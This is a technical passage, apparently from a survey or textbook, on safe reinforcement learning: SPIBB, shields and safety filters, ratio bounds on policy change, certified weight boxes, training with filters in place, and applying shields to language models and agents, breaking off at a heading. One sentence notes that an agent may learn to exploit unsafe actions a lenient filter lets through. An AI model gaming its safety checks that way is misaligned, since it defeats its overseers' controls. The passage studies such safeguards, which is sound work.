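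The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. Petrik and colleagues proposed an approximation that assumes no error in the estimated effects of the baseline's own actions, since the records contain many examples of them. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline takes every action at least occasionally, the algorithm will ignore all estimation errors.

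A theorem in the same paper bounds the loss from using the best policy for the estimated model. Laroche and colleagues use it to calculate how much data would make the obvious method safe. Every action in every state must appear at least

N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ )

times, where V is the largest possible absolute return and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The factor (1 − γ)² reflects the way errors accumulate over the planning horizon, which is about 20 steps for γ = 0.95. The term 2^|S| allows for an action that might lead to any state.

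For 100 states, 4 actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95 and ζ = δ = 0.1, the formula requires about 25 million observations of each action in each state, or 10 billion in total. The record would have to contain far more than 10 billion observations, because the requirement also applies to actions that the baseline almost never takes.

### Keeping the baseline where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues' algorithm, *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB), changes the baseline policy only where there are enough observations, so the data need not cover every action in every state. If an action has appeared in a state no more often than a cut-off chosen by the designer, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for it. The algorithm gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those above the cut-off.

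The table shows this step for one state with a cut-off of 7.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Observations | 40 | 25 | 2 |
| Estimated value | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| New probability | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Action 3 has by far the highest estimated value, so a greedy method would always choose it. SPIBB leaves the action's probability at 0.2 because its estimate rests on two observations. It moves the other 0.8 to action 2, which has a higher estimated value than action 1. The algorithm then recalculates the values for the new policy and repeats the step in every state until the policy stops changing.

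SPIBB misses an opportunity if action 3 really is excellent, but if the two observations were lucky, the new policy takes the action no more often in that state than the baseline did. The safety proof combines each well-tested action and the baseline behaviour that follows it, up to the next state where the algorithm has a free choice, into one long action. This requires records produced by the baseline itself, so that they show what these long actions lead to.

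A variant of the algorithm can lower the probability of a rarely tested action but never raise it. If the estimated value of action 3 were 0.5, the variant would drop that action and give action 2 probability 1. Laroche and colleagues have no improvement guarantee for this variant, but in most of their experiments it was safer than the original and earned more reward. A reasonable baseline tends to avoid bad actions, so its rarely tried actions are often worth dropping. When they collected the data with a random policy instead, the original did slightly better.

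The benefit of SPIBB depends on how good the baseline is. On randomly generated problems with 50 states and a poor baseline, the obvious method was safe and earned more reward than SPIBB from small data sets, because almost any change was an improvement. With a very good baseline, only the two SPIBB algorithms avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs.

Laroche and colleagues also combined SPIBB with deep Q-learning to steer a simulated helicopter. Since the helicopter rarely returns to exactly the same state, they replaced the counts with a measure of how many similar states the data contained. Ordinary deep Q-learning from 10,000 to 30,000 recorded transitions produced policies considerably worse than the baseline. With SPIBB, average performance improved for every cut-off of at least 1, and performance in the worst 10% of runs improved for cut-offs of at least 8.

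### How much the bound is worth

SPIBB guarantees an admissible error of

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) · √( (2/N) · ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ) − G,

where N is now the cut-off and G is the improvement over the baseline in the estimated model. The formula applies even if the data cover only part of the environment. A higher cut-off reduces the first term but leaves fewer actions that the algorithm may change.

At the cut-offs used in practice, however, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. For a problem with 25 states and 4 actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, a cut-off of 7 makes the first term about 213, but returns between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2. Lowering that term to 0.1 would require a cut-off of about 32 million. The evidence that SPIBB is safe with small cut-offs therefore comes from experiments.

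*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) tightens the bound without changing the algorithm. The proof replaces an action with many possible outcomes with a chain of yes-or-no questions: does it lead to the first state, and if not, does it lead to the second? Each question has only two answers, so the term 2^|S| disappears and the cut-off grows with the logarithm of the number of states. In the example with 100 states, this lowers the cut-off from about 100 million to 21 million. A sharper confidence interval lowers it further, but it remains above 10 million, which Wienhöft and colleagues call infeasible in practice.

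They therefore tested the result indirectly. They chose an ordinary cut-off by hand, calculated its ζ, and then used the smaller cut-off that gives the same ζ under their analysis. On the 25-cell grid, the policies began to improve with about half as much data. This is a practical gain, although the shared ζ may itself be too large to be informative.

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) reports that in its experiments the guarantees became helpful only with huge amounts of data. It also shows that an earlier group of algorithms, which allow limited changes to uncertain actions, was not provably safe, and proposes a corrected version.

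Knowledge about the environment can reduce the data required. Simão studied problems in which each part of the state depends on only a few others, as when a drone's battery charge does not affect the wind. Observations from one state then help estimate what happens in many others, and algorithms that used this structure needed orders of magnitude less data than ones that ignored it. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) also uses known structure to learn more from each observation. In the cart example, if the designer knows that gusts are equally frequent along the whole track, a single count of gusts can be used for every cell.

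Sometimes the records show what people did but not the rule they followed, so SPIBB has no baseline probabilities to copy. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves that safety bounds still hold when the algorithm estimates these probabilities from the data. If doctors chose a treatment in 30 of 100 recorded cases of the same kind, the estimate is 0.3.

None of this limits how often the agent enters the failure set, and SPIBB copies the baseline where the data is sparsest. If action 3 in the table leads over a cliff, the new policy will take it with probability 0.2, as the baseline did. The method assumes that the baseline has already been shown to be safe.

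### Shielding the baseline and the improvement

Galesloot and colleagues removed this assumption in May 2026 by combining SPIBB with a shield computed from the same records. Their safety requirement is to reach a target state without first entering an unsafe one. The shield uses the interval MDP described earlier. It allows an action only if the agent could still meet the requirement with a high enough probability afterwards, even with the worst probabilities in the intervals. If no action in a state qualifies, the shield allows the safest one and any others that are nearly as safe.

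The method first uses the shield to remove forbidden actions from the baseline policy and spreads their probability evenly over the allowed ones. It then runs SPIBB from this shielded baseline, using the shield again to hold every forbidden action at probability zero.

Suppose the shield forbids action 2 in the earlier example. Its probability of 0.3 is split equally between the other two actions.

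| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| SPIBB without a shield | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shielded baseline | 0.65 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Shielded SPIBB | 0.65 | 0 | 0.35 |

SPIBB cannot improve the shielded baseline in this state. It must keep the probability of action 3 at 0.35 because the data contain only two observations of it, and action 1 is the only other action left.

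Action 3, which was tried only twice, now has a probability of 0.35 instead of 0.2. The shield limits the danger because it allows the action only if it is safe enough under the worst probabilities in its intervals, which are very wide after two observations. The return has no similar protection, and the policy now takes an action of almost unknown value nearly twice as often as the original baseline did. Moving the whole 0.3 to action 1 would avoid this increase, since a shield may redistribute the removed probability in any way without making an allowed action unsafe.

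Galesloot and colleagues give two separate guarantees:

- With probability at least 1 − δ₁, every action the shield allows is safe enough in the real environment.
- With probability at least 1 − δ₂, the new policy earns no less than the *shielded* baseline, up to an error ζ.

If δ₁ and δ₂ are both 0.1, the two statements hold together with probability at least 0.8. The second statement does not rule out a large loss compared with the original baseline, which may have got its return by taking risks that the shield forbids. The SPIBB proof is also difficult to carry over because it requires that the baseline in the comparison produced the records, and here the unshielded baseline produced them.

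The first guarantee covers each decision from the current state onwards and does not count past risk, so the risk over a whole run can still exceed the threshold. Galesloot and colleagues chose this kind of shield because it is easier to compute.

They tested it on four simulated tasks: randomly generated problems with traps, a boat that gets more reward the closer it is to a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes, and a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states. For each task and data set size, they ran 1,000 experiments with new data and recorded the average return over all runs and over the ten worst. They also tested the shield with DUIPI, an older algorithm that lowers the value of actions with uncertain outcomes.

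The shield helped most when data were scarce. On small data sets, both algorithms generally achieved higher returns with the shield, and the gain was usually larger in the worst runs than on average. In Pac-Man, even the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every data set size. On large data sets, the shielded and unshielded versions tended to reach similar returns.

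In the frozen lake environment, the shielded algorithms almost never produced a policy with a negative return. With little data, their policies avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. The unshielded policies also failed to reach the goal, and they took unsafe actions.

Part of the shielded algorithms' advantage may come from the extra information they received about which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The researchers also judged safety by the return. In these tasks, a negative return proves that the agent sometimes fails, but an agent that sometimes fails can still have a positive return. The cut-offs were 3 and 7, far too low for the improvement bound to give a meaningful guarantee.

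More data sometimes made the shielded baseline worse. As the intervals narrowed, the shield allowed actions it had previously blocked, and the baseline took them. A fixed risk threshold can therefore suit a small data set but be too permissive for a large one.

### Limiting how far the probabilities may move

Another approach starts from a policy known to fail rarely and limits how much it can change. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) uses this limit to bound the new policy's probability of failure without a model of the environment.

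The first step is to run the safe policy for many episodes. If it never fails in n independent episodes, its failure probability per episode is at most ε₀ with confidence 1 − (1 − ε₀)ⁿ. For example, 1,000 episodes without a failure give 99.9% confidence that this probability is at most 0.7%. A similar formula applies if some episodes fail.

The new policy must then satisfy

π′(a | s) ≤ α · π₀(a | s)

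for every state and action, where π₀ is the safe policy and α is at least 1. With α = 1.2 and original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the new probabilities can be at most 0.6, 0.36 and 0.24.

The transition probabilities along a path stay the same, and each choice becomes at most α times as likely, so a path with T choices becomes at most αᵀ times as likely. Adding up all the paths that end in failure gives

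ε′ ≤ ε₀ · αᵀ,

where ε′ is the failure probability of the new policy. The proof does not need to identify the dangerous actions. It allows for the possibility that every increase in probability falls on a path to failure.

This product of ratios also appears in importance sampling and causes the same difficulty there with long episodes. In the SPIBB example, the probability of action 2 rose from 0.3 to 0.8, a ratio of 2.67. If the original policy fails on 0.9% of runs, five steps with that ratio are enough to push the bound above 1.

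Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazardous area. About 10,000 episodes with the original policy gave a bound of 0.9% on its failure probability. To keep the bound on the new policy small, they made the robot choose actions a tenth as often and limited episodes to 21 steps.

Two methods were then tried for making the robot faster. The first took a policy that had learned to drive straight for the goal regardless of the hazard, and at every step replaced its action distribution with the closest one that respected the ratio limit. The second trained the new policy with this correction already in place. Each setting was tested for 1,000 episodes.

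At α = 1.12, the guaranteed limit on failures was about 10%, and successful runs were 2.1% shorter on average. At α = 1.25, the limit was almost 100%, which made the guarantee useless. But an upper bound calculated from the test episodes stayed at about 2.5% over this whole range. For the policy trained with the correction, it was still about 2.5% at α = 100, where runs were 14.3% shorter. The other policy became 19.3% faster at α = 100 but failed much more often.

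The theorem therefore supports only a very small change to the policy, and the evidence for larger speed gains comes from tests. The allowed change shrinks as tasks get longer. With 100 steps instead of 21, keeping the limit at 10% would require an α of about 1.024, so no action's probability could rise by more than 2.4% of its original value.

### Certifying a set of networks

An agent that has learned to act safely on one task can forget how to do so when it trains on another. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) addresses this problem by limiting the weights of the policy network, the numbers that training adjusts.

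The designer supplies a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it could lead directly to a failure state. A program uses this rule to list every state with at least one unsafe action. It then searches for a range around each of the original network's weights such that every network with weights in these ranges ranks a safe action first in all the listed states. Together, the ranges form a box around the original weights.

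To check a box, the program calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, if a weight lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and its input is 2, their product lies between 1.6 and 2.4. Passing such ranges through every layer gives a lower limit on the probability of the safe actions that holds for every network in the box. This limit can be lower than the true minimum, so the program may reject a larger box that is actually safe.

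In a state with m safe actions, their total probability must exceed m/(m + 1), which guarantees that the most probable action is safe. At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(m + 1), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that. With three safe actions, for example, the total must exceed 0.75, so at least one safe action has more than 0.25 and the unsafe actions together have less than 0.25. For simplicity, the method applies the strictest of these thresholds to all the listed states.

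The program makes the box as large as it can, and the agent then trains on the new task with an ordinary algorithm. After each update, any weight outside its range is reset to the nearest end of that range. For example, if the range is 0.35 to 0.45 and an update changes the weight to 0.48, it is reset to 0.45. This keeps the network in the box throughout training, so the theorem guarantees that its most probable action remains safe in every listed state of the old task. Unlike the ratio bound, this guarantee does not weaken as episodes get longer.

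Anisimov and colleagues compared this method with unrestricted training and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task. The table shows averages over ten training runs on a 16-cell frozen lake, where the new task had holes in different places.

| Training on the new task | Safe episodes, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|
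| None | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unrestricted | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

On a second task, the agent had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. All three methods kept every episode of the old task safe, but only SafeAdapt chose a safe action in every listed state, while the other two did so in 93% of them. SafeAdapt's reward on the old task still fell from 1.96 to 0.91, because the certificate covers only safety, not performance. On larger lakes of up to 64 cells, SafeAdapt remained perfectly safe on the old task and lost a little reward on the new one.

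The guarantee requires a finite set of states and at least one safe action in each listed state. The cart on its track fails the second condition if the rule looks only one step ahead, because every action in state (9, 2) leads over the cliff. The designer would first have to compute the safe region and mark every action that leaves it as unsafe. The certificate also does not cover holes that appear only in the new task, and the box may contain no network that performs well on that task.

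It also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. In a state with three safe actions, a certified network can still give an unsafe action a probability of almost 0.25. An agent that samples its actions from the network's probabilities, as agents usually do during training, could therefore fall into a hole on the old task even if its network never leaves the box.

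## Training a policy with the transformation in place

A shield's safety guarantee holds for any policy, so a designer can train a policy without a shield and add one at deployment, or keep the shield in place from the first training step. The deployed system is equally safe either way, but the choice affects what happens during training and how well the policy performs afterwards.

### Attaching the shield early or late

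Training without a shield leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and saves the time needed to run a shield at every step. The agent will fail repeatedly while it learns, so this is practical only in a simulator. The policy may also come to depend on actions that the shield will later block. For example, Yun and colleagues' quadrotor followed its path much less accurately when they added the filter only after training.

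Another effect is *chattering*. Oh and colleagues describe how a policy trained without regard to its filter may repeatedly propose unsafe actions, so that control switches back and forth between the policy and the filter. A car might speed up towards a wall, brake because of the filter, and speed up again as soon as the filter allows it.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested several ways of including the filter in training, in simulation and on a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor. They report that the controller learned to account for the filter and performed better as a result.

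One drawback is that the designer needs a working shield before training starts and has to run it at every training step. The shield also limits what the agent experiences. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalise, and that a restrictive shield may keep it from finding the best policy. Overruling the agent's actions also complicates learning.

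### Which action gets the credit

A learning algorithm records each step as the state, the action, the reward and the next state. When a shield overrules the agent, the algorithm could store either the action the agent proposed or the one the shield substituted. Suppose the cart is in cell 5 at speed 2 and the agent proposes accelerating, but the shield makes the cart brake. Krasowski and colleagues list four ways to record this step.

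| Name | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Accelerate | The reward received |
| Adaption penalty | Accelerate | The reward received, minus a penalty |
| Safe action | Brake | The reward received |
| Both | Accelerate and brake, in separate records | With the penalty for accelerating, without it for braking |

If the policy proposes accelerating and the shield brakes instead, a naive training record pairs the result of braking with the proposed acceleration. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends assigning the reward to the action that the shield chose.

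However, recording only the executed action can cause a worse problem. Suppose a Q-learning agent estimates the value of accelerating at 50, holding at 40 and braking at 10, and the last two estimates are correct. It proposes accelerating, and the shield makes it brake. The safe-action record updates only the estimate for braking, so the estimate for accelerating stays at 50 and the agent proposes it again next time. The cart brakes on almost every visit, although holding has four times the value. With naive records, the estimate for accelerating falls towards 10 and the agent switches to holding. That lower estimate is correct for *proposing* to accelerate under this shield, and the agent can only choose between proposals.

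The naive record causes errors when the agent applies what it has learned to other states. For example, accelerating is safe in cell 3 at speed 2, but a neural network that has learned from cell 5 that "accelerate" slows the cart down may undervalue it in cell 3 too. The estimate also becomes wrong if the designer relaxes the shield.

Storing both records avoids the endless proposals and still teaches the agent what braking does. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives compatible advice, which is to train the critic, the part of the algorithm that estimates values, on the executed action as well as the proposed one. If the agent is given a list of safe actions in advance, it doesn't need separate records, because the action it chooses is always the one executed.

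The learning algorithm matters too. Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions that another policy chose, while standard PPO is *on-policy* and is designed for data from its own current policy. Krasowski and colleagues therefore consider safe-action records a better fit for off-policy algorithms.

### When the nearest safe action is not the best one

With continuous actions, a filter usually projects an unsafe action onto the nearest safe one. Suppose again that a robot's action is a pair of numbers, and that an action is safe if the numbers add up to at most 2. Let the expected return of action (a₁, a₂) be

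20 − (a₁ − 3)² − 9(a₂ − 1)².

The best action overall is (3, 1), with a return of 20, but it is unsafe. The best safe action is (1.2, 0.8), with a return of 16.4. Projection instead chooses the nearest safe action, (2, 0), which has a return of 10. It does so because it gives errors in both numbers equal weight, even though an error in the second lowers the return nine times as much as an equal error in the first.

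Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that projecting a learned policy can give a policy that is safe but not the best safe one. For Q-learning, they propose dropping the projection and choosing the safe action with the highest estimated value. If the estimates are correct for all safe actions, this gives the best safe policy. The learning rule must also use only safe actions when estimating the value of the next state. Choosing actions this way can take more computation than a projection, because a neural network's value estimates may have many local peaks.

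Policy gradient methods need a different correction. They repeatedly adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that increases the return. At the executed action (2, 0), the return rises fastest in the direction (2, 18), which is the sum of two parts:

- (−8, 8) points along the boundary of the safe set, towards the best safe action.
- (10, 10) points straight out of the safe set, and the filter cancels any movement in that direction.

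For a policy that always proposes a single action, Gros and colleagues multiply the gradient by a matrix that removes the cancelled part. Without this matrix, the estimated gradient is biased and the algorithm keeps pushing the proposal outwards. This would be harmless if each state had its own parameters, but a neural network uses the same parameters in all states, so the push also changes the policy's actions in other states.

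For a policy that draws its actions at random, the correct gradient formula uses the probability of the *proposed* action and the value of the *executed* one. Using the probability of the executed action would not work, because projection concentrates probability on the boundary and leaves no ordinary density there. Gros and colleagues illustrated this version on one simulated system that had to stay inside a disc. Their corrections make the gradient estimates right on average, but training can still end at a policy that is only locally optimal.

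### Pushing against the filter

Even with a correct gradient, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions. Suppose a robot may safely accelerate at up to 1 m/s², the best acceleration is 0.5, and the policy proposes 3. The filter reduces this to 1. It would also reduce 2.9 or 3.1 to 1, so small changes in the proposal don't affect the return, and the agent gets no signal that a lower acceleration would be better. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*.

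Its effect depends on how the designer connects the filter to the learning algorithm. If the filter is part of the environment, the critic learns that all accelerations above 1 have the same value. A perfect critic would be flat there, but a real critic's errors create a slope that sometimes leads the policy back to safe actions. If the filter is the last layer of the policy network, the algorithm differentiates through the projection, so the derivative there is zero regardless of the critic's errors.

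Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements, so any difference comes from the learning process. For algorithms that sample actions from a stochastic policy and estimate only state values, such as A2C, the individual updates are also identical.

The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. If the filter executes 1, the squared distance is 4 for a proposal of 3 and 3.61 for 2.9, so the agent gains by proposing actions closer to the safe set. When the filter is part of the policy, designers usually add this distance directly to the training loss. This added term can bring proposals to the boundary of the safe set but no further, and it doesn't account for how an action affects later corrections. Markgraf and colleagues instead train a second critic to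 predict all future penalties, which can also move proposals into the interior of the safe set.

They compared these methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, managing a building's energy use and navigating around obstacles. Each method had seven training runs per task. Using TD3, an algorithm for policies that always propose a single action, they found the following:

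- Without remedies, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better on three tasks and slightly worse on the pendulum. Some runs with the filter inside the policy did not converge.
- With remedies, at least one version with the filter inside the policy matched or beat the other arrangement on every task, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

The main results use the best of four penalty weights for each method, so a designer would have to search for a good weight to reproduce them. On the pendulum, a large weight could greatly reduce the return when the filter was part of the environment.

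A penalty also changes the training objective. In the navigation task, the shortest path runs close to the obstacles, and every remedy slightly reduced A2C's performance. In the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, penalties for corrections also led the robots to a worse path.

### Why a filter need not cost any reward

Despite these difficulties, filtering does not always limit what an agent can achieve. Oh and colleagues proved this in a theorem they released in October 2025 and published in July 2026.

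Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes a in state s. The filter is *perfect* if φ(s, a) is always safe and φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe. The *filtered MDP* is the environment as the agent experiences it through this filter: proposing a has the reward and transition probabilities of φ(s, a). The theorem has three parts:

- **Safety.** The agent stays in the safe region throughout training, whatever policies the algorithm tries.
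- **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on every fixed MDP with bounded rewards and discounting also converges on the filtered one.
- **Optimality.** If a policy's return in the filtered MDP is within ε of the best possible, then running it through the same filter in the real environment gives a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

Safety and convergence follow for the same reasons as with finite shields. Every executed action keeps the agent in the safe region, and a fixed filter and a fixed environment together form another fixed MDP.

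To prove optimality, Oh and colleagues compare two equations. The best value in the filtered MDP satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ],

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). The best value of a safe policy satisfies

V(s) = max over safe actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ],

where s′ follows a. As a runs through all actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones, so the two maxima are equal. For the cart in cell 5 at speed 2, suppose holding is worth 40 and braking 10, and the filter turns accelerating into braking. The agent's three proposals are then worth 10, 40 and 10, with a maximum of 40. The two safe actions have the same maximum.

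With γ below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values match in every state of the safe region. A filtered policy also takes the same actions and earns the same rewards whether the filter is counted as part of the policy or part of the environment, so the shortfall ε is the same in both cases.

Hunt and colleagues had proved a similar equivalence for a shield that replaces unsafe actions with random safe ones. The newer theorem covers any perfect filter that follows a fixed rule. It also covers continuous states and actions, and policies that are only nearly optimal.

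### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires all of the following:

- A perfect filter exists, and its rule never changes.
- The safe region is not empty, and every training episode starts in it.
- The transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, the rewards are bounded, and γ is below 1.
- The same filter runs after training.
- For convergence, the algorithm's own conditions, such as suitable step sizes and enough exploration, also hold in the filtered MDP.
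- The safe region is closed, and the spaces and functions involved are measurable, a technical condition that practical systems normally meet.

The theorem does not cover an adaptive shield like the one Brorholt and colleagues recompute every 1,000 episodes, because each update changes the environment the agent is learning in. Convergence proofs for algorithms such as Q-learning also usually assume that the agent stores a separate value for each state and action. Most neural networks have no convergence proof that could carry over to training with a shield.

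Few practical filters are perfect. If a filter is too cautious but always leaves permitted actions alone, the same argument shows that the agent can match the best policy that uses only permitted actions. If the cart's filter also blocked holding, the best value in the example would fall from 40 to 10. If a filter is too lenient, the safety guarantee fails, and the agent may learn to exploit the unsafe actions it lets through.

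The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best policy that never fails, which may get less reward than a policy with some risk of failure. It does not bound how long learning takes, a question Oh and colleagues leave to future work.

### Two filters on a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. The agent drove a small car with two powered wheels. In the Goal task, it had to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall.

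The agent observed 72 numbers in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task, far too many for a grid. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and a network that estimates how safe each state is. They built two filters from these:

- The *value-based* filter overrules an action if the network's estimate is too low.
- The *rollout-based* filter is a form of model predictive shielding. It allows an action only if the fallback policy could then bring the car to a safe stop within 100 simulated steps.

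The researchers trained the task policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. They compared this policy with SAC without a filter, where every violation ended the episode, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO). They ran each method five times.

The car had no violations during task training with the rollout-based filter. It had some with the value-based filter because the network's estimates contained errors, but fewer than with either unfiltered method. In the Goal task, both filtered agents reached about the same return as unfiltered SAC. In the Circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned much faster than the others and reached a higher final return. CPO learned far more slowly in both tasks.

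These results agree with the theorem but do not test it exactly, because neither filter is perfect. The rollout-based filter rejects a safe action whenever the fallback policy fails to stop the car in time. The violation counts also exclude violations during the fallback policy's training, which took 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 for the Goal task and 150,000 for the Circle task. The filter could serve many tasks with the same car and obstacles, but someone must first train its fallback policy where failures do no damage.

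### When a shield makes learning faster

The filter sped up learning only in the Circle task. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because the task rewards speed, which takes an unfiltered car into the wall, so the filter spares the agent many useless attempts. In the Goal task, the direct path is often free of obstacles, so the filter has less to prevent.

The level of risk a shield accepts also affects learning. In the windy-city demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in November 2025, the drone learned faster and earned more reward with a risk threshold of 0.03 or 0.05 than with no shield or a zero-risk shield. The shields that allowed some risk kept the drone only slightly further from the buildings than it flew without a shield.

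The shielded drone's advantage over the unshielded one must come from the learning process, because every policy that the shield allows is also available without it, so the best unshielded policy earns at least as much. The unshielded agent did not find such a policy during training, whereas the shielded agent had fewer bad routes to search. The zero-risk shield, however, removed good routes, and more training could not recover them.

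Pranger and Könighofer found a similar benefit on a grid where the agent had a 10% chance of slipping north or south on sloping tiles near lava. They tested shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and averaged five runs. With either shield, the agent earned a high reward early in training and seldom fell into the lava. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training.

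### Learning to manage without the shield

A policy that is optimal in the filtered MDP can be dangerous without its filter, because it may rely on the filter to correct the unsafe actions it proposes. Yun and colleagues' quadrotor, for instance, never flew safely once they removed the filter.

Sometimes the filter is available only during training, for example because it relies on planning that is too slow to use after deployment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduces a method called SAILR for this case. SAILR requires a fallback policy that is safe with high probability from the start but need not earn any reward. The fallback policy takes over when a proposed action is too much riskier than the action it would take itself.

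The learning algorithm's data differ from the actual run by recording the intervention as the end of the run, with a reward of −1. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent receives at least 1 less than if the fallback policy had continued. This strongly discourages interventions, and any standard algorithm can learn from the data.

Let π* be any policy chosen for comparison, such as the best safe one, and let π̂ be a learned policy within ε of the best return in the altered problem. If the intervention rule meets certain technical conditions, then

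J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2p/(1 − γ) + ε,

where p is the probability that π* would trigger an intervention. The failure probability of π̂ *without the shield* is at most that of the fallback policy plus ε.

The safety bound holds because π̂'s return is within ε of the best. If π̂ triggered interventions with probability greater than ε, replacing the actions that triggered them with the fallback policy's actions would raise its return by more than ε, which is impossible.

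These bounds are useful only when p and ε are small. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. The first bound then allows a loss of 2 plus ε if p is 1%, but more than 40 if p is 20%. The safety bound adds the same ε to the fallback policy's probability of failure, so if ε is 0.01 and the fallback fails on 0.5% of runs, the limit is 1.5%. But a policy that reaches 99% of the highest possible return may have an ε of 1, and the bound then allows it to fail every time. The failure probability in the bound is also discounted, so late failures count for less than early ones.

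The evidence that SAILR works in practice is mainly experimental. Wagener and colleagues combined it with PPO in simulated robotics tasks. This combination produced only a small fraction of the unsafe training runs that standard constrained methods did, and the final policies performed well and ran safely without interventions.

### Comparing the transformations during training

Different transformations give the agent different experience to learn from. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones makes the agent try all the safe actions more often. Projection makes it try actions on the boundary of the safe set too often, and a fixed fallback controller makes it try a single action too often. Masking preserves the agent's own way of exploring.

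In the comparison by Krasowski and colleagues described earlier, every method kept the system safe. Replacement did better on average than projection or masking, and adding a penalty for each correction improved the results further.

The two tasks, one with a pendulum and one with a quadrotor, require keeping the system near a balanced position in the middle of the safe region. This may favour random replacement over projection, because good actions tend to lie in the interior of the safe set, while projection usually gives an action on its boundary. The ranking could be different in a task such as navigating close to obstacles, where the best action often lies on the boundary.

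### Software for adding a shield

Until recently, users could compute a shield with a tool called Tempest, but to add it to a training program they had to extract the results from Tempest's output and write their own code to apply them. In June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer released TempestPy, the Python library mentioned earlier, which connects Tempest to Gymnasium, the standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments.

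The user takes three steps:

1. Supply a safety model and a requirement, such as avoiding unsafe states for 15 steps. For the grid worlds that come with the library, a single command writes the model.
2. Let the library compute the risk of every action in every state. It does this once, before training, and stores the results, so the user can try several thresholds without repeating the calculation.
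3. Wrap the environment in a shield. One wrapper gives the algorithm a list of safe actions, and another replaces unsafe actions after the agent has chosen.

The user decides whether to replace an unsafe action with a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the safe action with the highest estimated value. If no action in a state meets the safety threshold, the list of allowed actions contains only the least risky ones.

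The release also added algorithms with guaranteed error bounds for models that include both opponents and probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer plan to support larger models and to generate safety models automatically for other simulators, including Isaac Lab, which researchers use to train robots.

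## Applying the method to language models and their agents

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. It is a policy because it takes the text so far and returns a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The state is the prompt plus everything written since, the action is the next token, and the failure set F contains the texts that the designer considers harmful. Some language models also work as *agents*, which can issue *tool calls*, commands that other software carries out, such as a command to refund an order. For an agent, the action is a whole tool call, the state also includes the databases or machines that the tools affect, and F can contain effects such as an emptied bank account.

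Much of the earlier method still works for language models. A shield can mask tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities. The dynamics of text are known exactly, because adding a token to a text has only one outcome. The model can also stop writing or refuse as a simple fallback. If refusals and unfinished answers count as harmless, the safe region contains every text outside F, so the backward algorithm removes no further texts.

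F is hard to describe. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, and no simple formula separates the harmful ones from the rest. Designers therefore rely on a judge, usually another neural network trained on labelled examples. For agents, the dynamics are also hard to describe, since nobody can write down the transition probabilities of a customer or a website. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a shield needs a model of the environment and a specification to check against it, and that a language-model agent typically has neither.

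### A budget for harmful text

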